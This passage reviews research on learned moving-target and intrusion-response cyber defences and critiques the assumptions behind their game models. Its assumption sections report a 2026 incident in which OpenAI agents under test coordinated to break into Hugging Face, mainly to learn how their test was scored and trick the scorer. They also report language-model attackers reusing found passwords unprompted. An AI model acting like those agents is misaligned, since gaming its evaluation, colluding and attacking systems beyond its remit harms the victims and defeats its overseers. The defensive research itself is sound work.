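Some researchers have run a learned moving-target policy on physical devices. Huertas Celdrán, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *RL and Fingerprinting to Select Moving Target Defense Mechanisms for Zero-day Attacks*, used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, set up as a radio sensor for ElectroSense. ElectroSense is a public project that collects data on radio use around the world. They infected the sensor with six malware samples and gave the defender four techniques:

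- Change the device's network address, so that a remote controller can't reach it.
- Create dummy files for ransomware to encrypt, then find and stop the encrypting process.
- Change the file extensions, so that ransomware overlooks the files.
- Switch between sets of shared software libraries, which removes the malicious libraries that rootkits (programs that hide an intruder) depend on.

The defender moves only after an alarm. A neural network that has learned the device's normal behaviour checks 46 measurements, such as system calls and network activity, and raises the alarm when they look unusual. A deep Q-learning program then picks one of the four techniques and waits two minutes. If the device looks normal again, the program earns a reward of 1; otherwise it loses 1 and tries another technique.

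| Malware | Technique that works | How often the program picks it | How often the detector notices the infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataleak (remote control) | New address | 100% | 100% |
| Ransomware | Dummy files or new extensions | 97% | 100% |
| Bdvl (rootkit) | Library switch | 93% | 100% |
| Jakoritar (remote control) | New address | 77% | 7% |
| The Tick (remote control) | New address | 64% | 7% |
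| Beurk (rootkit) | Library switch | 15% | 5% |

The last column matters more than the one before it, because the program acts only when the detector raises an alarm. The detector also raises an alarm on a healthy device 5 percent of the time, so an alarm is hardly more likely on a device infected with The Tick than on a healthy one.

Weak detection also corrupts the rewards. The detector classifies the device as normal, and so rewards the program, about 94 percent of the time after a wrong move against The Tick but only 88 percent of the time after the right one. The program still chose the right technique in 64 percent of cases, perhaps because it carried over what it had learned from Dataleak, which requires the same technique. Beurk resembles normal behaviour because Huertas Celdrán and colleagues ran it without letting it do any harm. When they supplied perfect rewards for Beurk, the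 program's accuracy rose to 67 percent.

The tests show that a small device can run such a defence. The program and the four techniques take up less than 1 megabyte of storage. Memory use peaked at about 80 percent, and the ransomware and the sensor's normal work accounted for about 70 points of that. Learning on a device in service would be riskier, because each wrong choice leaves the malware running for another two minutes.

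A single device also encounters few attacks. *CyberForce* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) connected ten newer Raspberry Pis so that they could share what they learned. Each device trains its own neural network and sends only its parameters to a server, which combines them into one model and sends it back. This method, called federated learning, keeps the data about each device's behaviour private.

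When every device had been exposed to all six malware samples, the shared model chose the right technique more than 98 percent of the time. It reached 96 percent after 400 episodes per device, while a single learner needed 1,300. But the ten devices used 4,000 episodes in total, so sharing saves time only if many devices are under attack at once.

The shared model was less accurate when the devices had encountered different malware. When each device had not encountered three of the six samples, accuracy fell to between 60 and 85 percent. Results were inconsistent for malware that no device had encountered. With ten devices, the model still chose the right technique against Bdvl 95 percent of the time, apparently because the same technique is the right one against the other rootkit. With twenty devices, its accuracy in the same test was 0 percent for Bdvl and three other samples.

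The newer detector flags more than 99 percent of infections, but after a wrong move against The Tick, Beurk, Jakoritar or Dataleak it almost always classifies the device as normal. Rewards from this detector could not have taught the program which technique works against these four, and Feng and colleagues don't explain how it learned well enough to reach these high scores.

They also tested an intruder who attacks the learning itself by making captured devices send the server damaged models. When the server simply averaged the models, one captured device in ten cut accuracy to nearly 50 percent. The Krum rule instead adopts the single model most similar to the others, and it kept accuracy above 95 percent even when seven devices in ten sent damaged models. However, the damage was random noise, so the damaged models also differed from one another. If the captured devices all sent the same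 false model, Krum might adopt it.

The malware in both experiments behaved the same way throughout, whatever the defence did. Huertas Celdrán and colleagues also assumed that malware does not try to disguise its behaviour. A new address protects the sensor only until the malware reports that address to its controller.

### A learned defender on a 37-machine network

Most learned defenders on emulated networks respond to an intrusion by cutting machines off. Although this is not moving-target defence, experiments with these defenders test whether a policy trained in a simulator can work with real alerts. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, on a cyber range, an emulated network built for security exercises. The network had 37 machines and simulated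 staff who sent emails, opened files and logged in remotely.

An automated attack tool called Lore had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. Lore ignored machines off the fastest path to the payroll server in its "guided" setting and chose targets more randomly in its "exploratory" setting. It decides what to do next as it goes, but it doesn't learn from the defender's behaviour. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait.

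Nyberg and colleagues compared a hand-written rule, which responds to every alert, with two learned policies. Both policies learned from 2 million steps in a simulator, with no further training on the range. For one of them, the simulator added false alarms and missed detections at a rate of 1 percent. At every step, each machine that the attacker controlled or the defender had disabled added to the defender's cost. The table gives average costs with simulated staff present, where lower is better.

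| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned without false alarms | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned with false alarms | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The policy trained with false alarms did better than the rule against both attackers, and much better than the policy trained without them. Real alerts were noisier than those in either simulator. With staff present, each kind of alert fired falsely about 3.3 percent of the time. The policy trained without false alarms mistook many of these for attacks and disabled machines that people were using.

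Against the guided attacker, every automated defender did worse than no defender. Lore broke into few valuable machines in this setting, so most interventions caused more disruption than they prevented. The better learned policy would have been worth running only if the intrusions had done about 3.4 times as much damage. Against the exploratory attacker, that policy reduced the average cost by 21 percent, but its results varied widely from run to run.

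The human operators had by far the lowest penalty against the exploratory attacker, but did about as well as doing nothing against the guided one. They were good at recognising false alarms. Only five people took part, two against the exploratory attacker and three against the guided one, all with experience of reading security logs. The small sample alone doesn't explain the gap of nearly 6,000 points between the operators and the learned policy against the exploratory attacker, since the two operators' penalties were 3,133 and 2,617.

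A test needs rounds without an active defender for comparison. During the experiments, a fault kept Lore from attacking properly for several rounds, and the researchers credited its failure to the defenders. They noticed the fault only when the network did just as well without a defender. From then on, they started each day by having Lore attack an undefended network.

Nyberg and colleagues also reviewed earlier tests of learned defenders on emulated networks. All of these networks had fewer than ten hosts, and every defender was built for a network that stays the same, so adding a machine would mean retraining. In one of them, a test of moving-target defence, Kyriakopoulos and colleagues (2026) emulated five hosts and trained the defender with tabular Q-learning and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating Q-values.

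### Getting a policy out of the simulator

Training on an emulated network avoids having to transfer a defender from a simulator to real software, but every action then takes real time. Du and Kiekintveld (2026), in *FOE-Dreamer*, cite an early experiment in which policies from the CybORG simulator succeeded only 66 percent of the time on the matching emulator. They therefore trained their defender on eight virtual machines running real services with real vulnerabilities. The "operational networks" in the paper's title are emulated networks like this one, with simulated users and attackers.

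The defender can isolate or reboot a machine, monitor it more closely, plant a decoy, or wait. This setup is not moving-target defence. One of the two scripted attackers withdraws from a machine as soon as something looks like a decoy, and the other takes the risk if the target is valuable.

An episode takes about eight minutes, so eight copies of the network running for three days can produce at most about 4,100 episodes, or 415,000 steps. This is roughly a fifth of what the Swedish team used in its simulator. To compensate, Du and Kiekintveld have the program learn a model of the network and practise inside it. The model separates the effects of the defender's actions from the background activity of users. A neural network also learns to predict the attacker's next action.

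After three days, this defender lost 48 points per episode against the cautious attacker and 38 against the bold one. Rainbow, a strong version of deep Q-learning, lost 102 and 76 after the same training time. A hand-written rule lost 138 and 88, and a defender that did nothing lost 178 and 285.

The comparison favours the new method because it received the attacker's true actions during training, as examples for its predictions, and Rainbow did not. A version without the attacker predictions or the separate treatment of user activity lost 78 and 58, which keeps a little under half of the lead over Rainbow. When the defender could not tell which attacker it faced, it also sometimes isolated and restored the same machine repeatedly, disrupting users needlessly.

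A defender who wants to audit a policy on an emulated network needs to transfer attackers from a simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026, *Crossing the Cyber Divide*) studied whether a learned attacker can move to another environment without retraining. Simulators describe the same situation in different ways, so the researchers translated observations and actions into common stages of an attack, such as finding a service or exploiting it. A neural network then made the translated observations from the two simulators look alike.

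An attacker trained in one simulator, CyberWheel, won 60.5 percent of its games there and 45.2 percent in another, NetSecGame. An attacker that chose actions at random won 0.2 percent. With the translation alone, the attacker won 99.1 percent in CyberWheel but only 47.4 percent in NetSecGame. Success in the training simulator therefore poorly predicted success elsewhere. In a third simulator, which differed more from CyberWheel, the full method won all 20 games and the translation alone won none.

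The emulator results are much weaker evidence. Saika and colleagues compared how often the transferred attackers and an attacker native to the emulator used each type of action. The mixes were similar, with a difference of 0.085 to 0.087 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.111 without the transfer method. But two attackers can use the same mix of actions in a different order and get different results, and the study leaves full tests on the emulator to future work. The experiments also include no moving defence, so they don't test whether a transferred attacker would cope with one.

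### No trial on a network in everyday use

None of these studies tested a defence on a network in everyday use. The tests on physical sensors come closest, because the sensors ran the software of a real public project, but the researchers chose the malware and infected the devices themselves. Companies may have run trials without publishing them.

| Study | Where the defence ran | Does it move? | Is the policy learned? | Does the attacker adapt to it? |
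|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhad and colleagues | Five emulated hosts | Yes, on a fixed schedule | No | No |
| Huertas Celdrán and colleagues | One physical sensor | Yes, after an alarm | Yes | No |
| Feng and colleagues | Ten physical sensors | Yes, after an alarm | Yes | No |
| Nyberg and colleagues | 37 virtual machines | No | Yes | No |
| Du and Kiekintveld | Eight virtual machines | No | Yes | No |

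The last column shows the most important gap for a defence based on game theory, because the reason to solve a game is that the attacker adapts. Huertas Celdrán and colleagues' review of earlier work lists the Double Oracle defence for the server-control game and the Bayesian Stackelberg defence for web applications as tested only in simulation. None of the experiments above ran either policy.

The closest work on emulated networks concerns intrusion response. Du and Kiekintveld describe the Cyber Security Learning Environment, a platform that builds a simulator from measurements of an emulated network's behaviour. The program learns its strategy in the simulator and is then tested on the emulated network. Hammar and Stadler used the platform in 2023 to learn responses to attackers who change their behaviour. The same procedure could test a moving-target policy, with new attackers trained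 against the frozen defence before each run on the emulated network.

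## Which assumptions of the models fail in real deployments

A policy can do well in a simulator and badly on a real network for two reasons. The simulator may misrepresent the network's machines, users and attackers, which Hicks and colleagues call the virtualisation gap. The game built on the simulator may also misrepresent the defender's job, through what the learner observes, which actions it can choose, how time steps relate to events, and how well the reward expresses the defender's goal. They call this the modelling gap. Better virtual machines close only the virtualisation gap, so a policy trained on real software still learns the wrong behaviour if its reward is wrong.

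Seven assumptions recur in the games for moving-target defence. Four concern attackers and machines, and the other three concern payoffs, observations and time.

### Reconnaissance is slow and its results expire

The server-control game and the model of Li and colleagues both favour a defender who can move before the attack finishes.

A defender may have very little time to move before an attack succeeds. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models attack the same test server 100 times each. The first successful exploit came after about 15 to 30 seconds. If the defender rotates operating systems every 60 seconds, an attacker this fast who strikes at the start of a period controls the system for 30 to 45 seconds. If the rotation is every 300 seconds, the attacker controls it for at least 270 seconds. Erdem's server was deliberately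 weak and the prompt listed the stages of the attack, so a well-kept server should take longer to compromise. On the other hand, all four models were small or dated by late 2026.

Attackers had become faster before AI played much part. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Criminals who break in often pass their access to a second group, which may then install ransomware. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher puts most of the 2025 breaches down to human and organisational failures, not to AI.

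In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the attackers were many OpenAI agents working together while the company tested their hacking skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) states that the investigators identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of one agent finding a way to extract data, hundreds were using it.

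The server-control game allows the attacker one probe per step. Suppose instead that a swarm probes all ten servers at every step, while the defender reimages one server every four steps. Each server is then online for 33 of every 40 steps and is compromised after an average of five or six probes, so the defender controls about 1.4 of the ten servers on average. Reimaging a server at every step would keep seven of them offline.

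This attack would not be worthwhile under the game's payoffs, because ten probes subtract 2 points per step and holding every server earns only 0.98. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) warns that autonomous tools make broad, patient campaigns cheaper. The company recorded more than 17,000 events, and the attackers kept moving their own control servers between public services.

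He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and concluded that AI attackers still struggle with multi-stage attacks, and that contest-style tests overstate what these attackers can do. Their literature search ended in June 2026, a month before the agents at Hugging Face completed a multi-stage attack.

Some of what an attacker learns also stays useful after a move. At Hugging Face the agents collected credentials for cloud services and internal clusters, which would still work after a change of address or software stack. In about half of their runs, two of Erdem's four models took a password found on one service and tried it on another, although nobody had told them to. Hugging Face responded by replacing the credentials and rebuilding the compromised machines. A moving defence would have to do both regularly to make such knowledge useless.

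The patterns in an attacker's scans can also change. *LLM* (2026), whose title stands for a look-ahead defence, not a large language model, trains a neural network to predict which address the attacker will scan next, then moves hosts away from it. The prediction relies on each scan depending on the time of day and earlier scans, so the network could not predict the scans of an attacker who chose addresses at random.

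### The defender has the right list of attackers

The BSMG assumes that the defender knows every type of attacker and how common each is. In the web-application version, every attack is a software exploit.

Only 32 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks staff into giving up access, accounted for 11 percent, an earlier compromise for 10 percent and email phishing for 6 percent. Changing the software stack does little against a caller who persuades the help desk to reset a password. The mix of entry methods also changes quickly. The share of ransomware cases that began with an earlier compromise rose from 15 to 30 percent in one year.

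Attackers can also have goals that no defender would think to list. According to Forlini, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored, so they could trick the scorer. None of the attacker types in the games has a payoff for this kind of goal.

Even attackers that run the same AI model don't always behave alike. In Erdem's experiment, GPT-4o-mini used 98 different attack sequences in 100 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used 48. GPT-4o-mini tried the file-transfer service first in 82 percent of its runs, while Gemini usually started with the web application. A single "AI attacker" type would have to cover the variation both within and between models.

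Leaving out an attack usually makes the defence look better than it is. Wrong probabilities for the attacker types can make it look better or worse. In the two-configuration game, a defender who thinks that attackers with only exploit a are rare loses twice as much as necessary if they make up half of all attackers. If the real attackers are mostly beginners with weak exploits, the defender loses less than expected. Training against attackers outside the list reduces the damage from both mistakes but can't prepare the defender for an attack that the simulator doesn't contain.

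### Configurations fail separately

Both versions in the best mix for the web application use PostgreSQL, so a single working exploit for PostgreSQL would defeat both. The tool that converted the application between versions would probably also copy a mistake in the application's logic, such as a missing permission check.

Different products often share components as well. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free Java logging library used in products from many unrelated vendors. Rotating between two of those products would not have protected against the flaw.

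Attackers can also target layers below the part that moves. Kutscher describes ransomware groups that attack the hypervisor, the software that runs an organisation's virtual machines, and so disable all the machines at once. Espionage groups plant malware on routers and remote-access gateways, where they can read passwords passing through. Neither kind of attack depends on which software stack the server runs.

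In the two-configuration game, a shared flaw can make the defender lose far more than expected. Suppose an exploit works on both A and B, earns the attacker 3 and does damage of 5. A defender who doesn't know about it runs A 66 percent of the time and expects to lose 1.36. Exploit b then earns the attacker only 2.72, so the attacker uses the shared exploit and the defender loses 5 in every period.

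A defender who knows about the shared flaw can do much better, even without fixing it. If it runs A just under 62.5 percent of the time, exploit b earns the attacker slightly more than 3, so the attacker goes back to b and the defender loses about 1.5. This stops working once the shared exploit is worth more than 8 to the attacker, because b can never earn more than that.

### Switching is cheap and it works

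In the server-control game and the first web-application study, every move succeeds at a cost that the defender knows in advance.

In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) had language models propose new settings for firewalls, switches and routers and install them on an emulated network that ran the manufacturers' own software. The researchers then replayed the original attack. Only 46.7 percent of the changes both hindered the attack and kept the network connected. When a single model did all the work, the figure was 10.7 percent.

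Some of the remaining changes were harmless but useless, so fewer than 53 percent cut connections. The connectivity test was lenient. It consisted of one ping and one web request, and would not have detected a user losing a half-finished order. These were one-off changes made to block a known attack, whereas a moving defence makes changes repeatedly, so it has many more chances to break something.

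Preserving users' sessions through a move can also preserve an attacker's access. Kutscher reports that attackers steal session cookies and long-lived access tokens, which let them act as a user who has already logged in. Stolen sessions survive the move if the defender carries every session over to the new configuration, but ending all sessions makes every user log in again after each move.

Reimaging also works only if the defender has a clean copy and wipes the machine the intruder is in. Ransomware groups now delete backups and attack the systems that manage them. Mandiant found a back door, BRICKSTORM, that runs on network appliances and routinely survives restarts and standard clean-ups.

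The models rarely include staff time. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock, and the company advised users to replace their access tokens. An automated defence would save some of this work, but staff would still have to maintain the configurations and investigate failed moves. MTD-Playground provides the best evidence that this upkeep can be small, since no service went down in its ten runs, but it changed only routes on a five-host network.

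### Severity scores as payoffs

The remaining assumptions are part of the modelling gap. The web-application studies took their payoffs from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, but a severe flaw carries little risk if nobody attacks it. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk", and the user guide from FIRST, which owns CVSS, has a section headed "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk".

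FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS, compares it with severity scores. Fixing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more would mean fixing 50.7 percent of all published flaws, and attackers exploited only about 6 percent of those in the following month. EPSS covered about as many of the exploited flaws by selecting 6 percent of all published flaws.

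Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran an independent test with a stricter definition of exploitation. They scored 38,368 flaws from 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication and selected the top 5 percent under each system. Only 40 of all the flaws entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in the next 180 days. The selection by severity score included 5 of them, the selection by EPSS included 16, and 21 were in neither. For early 2026, the severity selection included 4 of 11 and the EPSS selection 3, which is too few cases to show a difference.

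Many flaws also have the same severity score. In the early-2026 group, 1,434 flaws scored 9.8. These ties can make a strong Stackelberg equilibrium too optimistic for the defender.

The scores are unstable. One flaw, published in December 2025, had a score of 9.9 from an outside provider a week later. Three weeks after that, the US database's own score for it was 8.8, and its EPSS probability of exploitation had risen from 3.5 to 63.8 percent. It was added to the catalogue in March because attackers had used it. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found very little agreement between four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws.

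Replacing severity with EPSS wouldn't give the defender correct payoffs either. Koscinski and colleagues point out that EPSS doesn't account for the damage a flaw can do or the defences of a particular organisation. In their study, fewer than 20 percent of the flaws that reached the catalogue had an EPSS probability above 50 percent at any time beforehand. The model has improved since then. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* puts the June 2026 version at 0.633, up from 0.514, on the company's own accuracy measure, where a perfect model scores 1.

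EPSS is more useful for deciding which exploits to give each attacker type. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the number of disclosed flaws has risen sharply, while the number with confirmed or likely exploitation has stayed about flat. A list copied from the whole database therefore includes many exploits that few attackers use.

The solver chooses the policy that looks best under the estimated payoffs, which favours policies whose losses the estimates understate. The loss it predicts therefore tends to be too low, even when the payoff errors are random and any one of them could make the defence look better or worse.

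### The defender sees every probe

In the main experiments of Eghtesad and colleagues, the defender detects every probe and gets no false alarms, whereas in FlipIt the defender sees nothing until it makes a move.

Real defenders fall in between. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim was the first to find evidence of the intrusion in 52 percent of cases, up from 43 percent the year before. Intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before they were detected, or 122 days in espionage cases. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

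Attackers can also generate misleading evidence. Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoy activity in its logs. In the server-control game, whether decoy probes help the attacker depends on the penalty for each probe. The Probe-Count-or-Period rule reimages a server after more than seven probes, and one reimage adds about 0.76 to the score of an attacker who wants to disrupt the service. At the standard penalty of 0.2 per probe, eight probes subtract 1.6, so provoking a reimage isn't worthwhile. At a penalty of 0.05, which Eghtesad and colleagues also tested, eight probes subtract only 0.4, so the attacker gains even if none of them succeeds.

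Hicks and colleagues call information that no real monitoring system could supply "magic" observations. The usual example is a simulator that reports directly whether an attacker has compromised a machine. Such perfect detection makes a defence look better than it is. Some simulators also supply too little information, reducing each machine to one or two bits although a human operator could read its full logs, and this can make a defence look worse than it is.

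### Everyone moves on the same clock

The server-control game and the BSMG divide time into equal steps, and each player acts once per step. On a real network, moves take different lengths of time and overlap, and attackers and users don't wait for the defender.

If a reimage takes seven minutes, each step in the server-control game lasts one minute, because a reimage takes seven steps. The game allows the attacker one command per minute, but Erdem's attackers issued at least a dozen per minute during their first exploit, which needed four to six commands and took 15 to 30 seconds.

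The length of a step also changes what the discount factor means. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps. If a step is a minute, a breach tomorrow counts less than a millionth as much as one now. The 1,000-step game then lasts under 17 hours, while the median intruder in Mandiant's cases stayed 14 days. The game therefore leaves out attackers who prepare quietly for a week, which usually makes the defence look better.

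FlipIt has no shared clock, but its takeovers are instantaneous. Hicks and colleagues mention R3ACE, which simulates events in continuous time, but its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

### What the workshop recommends

Hicks and colleagues think the learning algorithm is a smaller obstacle than describing network defence in a form from which a program can learn the right behaviour. Most of their advice concerns that description.

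They recommend starting with the actual network, its users' needs and the attackers it expects, and writing down what would count as success. The team should then build the smallest problem that has the same decision structure, check it against emulated or real software, and add detail in stages. They are wary of moderately realistic simulators, which can add complexity without behaving much more like the real network.

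To narrow the virtualisation gap, they advise modelling ordinary users from real logs and replacing scripted attackers with ones that vary and adapt. Where possible, attackers and defenders should learn against each other, as they do in moving-target defence games.

To narrow the modelling gap, the defender should observe only what its monitoring tools can report. Its actions should be operations that staff can carry out, with realistic durations. Rewards should be simple and few, because elaborate ones make it easier for the program to collect points without defending anything. If the players take turns, the team should test how much the order affects the learned policy.

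This advice is the judgement of experienced practitioners, and no experiment has compared teams that followed all of it with teams that didn't. Hicks and colleagues do cite a British defence programme that transferred an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware. The transfer had some success but needed a great deal of engineering.

### The case for simulated games

A payoff of 88.9 in the server-control game doesn't measure how many hours a real service will stay up. The game can still help a defender choose between strategies, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which strategy is best for that player.

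In the two-configuration game, the attacker switches exploits when the defender runs A with probability

p = (value of b) / (value of a + value of b) = 8 / (4 + 8) = 2/3

If both values are twice as high, p is still two-thirds, so the defender can tolerate a large error that affects every exploit equally. An error in only one of the values, however, moves the tipping point.

Simulation also shows which parameters are worth measuring. In the server-control game, cutting the probe penalty hardly changed the defender's score, so a precise estimate of the penalty matters little for that score. In the model of Li and colleagues, the weight on switching costs determined whether the system moved at all. A defender with time to measure only one parameter should therefore measure its own switching cost.

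Testing against a simulated attacker also makes predictable strategies easy to expose, because a real attacker can exploit a fixed rotation just as a simulated one can.

Rankings can still change when an error affects some strategies more than others, as happened when Saika and colleagues moved learned attackers between simulators. A defender should therefore vary the doubtful assumptions, starting with those that favour the defence, and trust a ranking only if it stays the same.

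| Assumption | Evidence | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance is slow and its results expire | AI attackers first exploited a weak test server within 15 to 30 seconds; stolen credentials survive a move | Flatters the defence |
| The defender has the right list of attackers | Exploits began 32 percent of intrusions in 2025 | Missing attacks usually flatter it; wrong odds can go either way |
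| Configurations fail separately | Software variants share databases, libraries and hypervisors | Flatters the defence |
| Switching is cheap and works | 46.7 percent of tested network changes hindered the attack and kept connections | Flatters moving over staying put |
| Payoffs are known | Severity scores picked 5 of 40 flaws that attackers later exploited | Either way, but the predicted loss tends to be too low |
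| The defender sees every probe | 52 percent of victims were the first to detect the intrusion | Flatters defences that rely on alarms |
| Everyone moves on the same clock | AI attackers issued at least a dozen commands a minute; the median intruder stayed 14 days | Usually flatters the defence |
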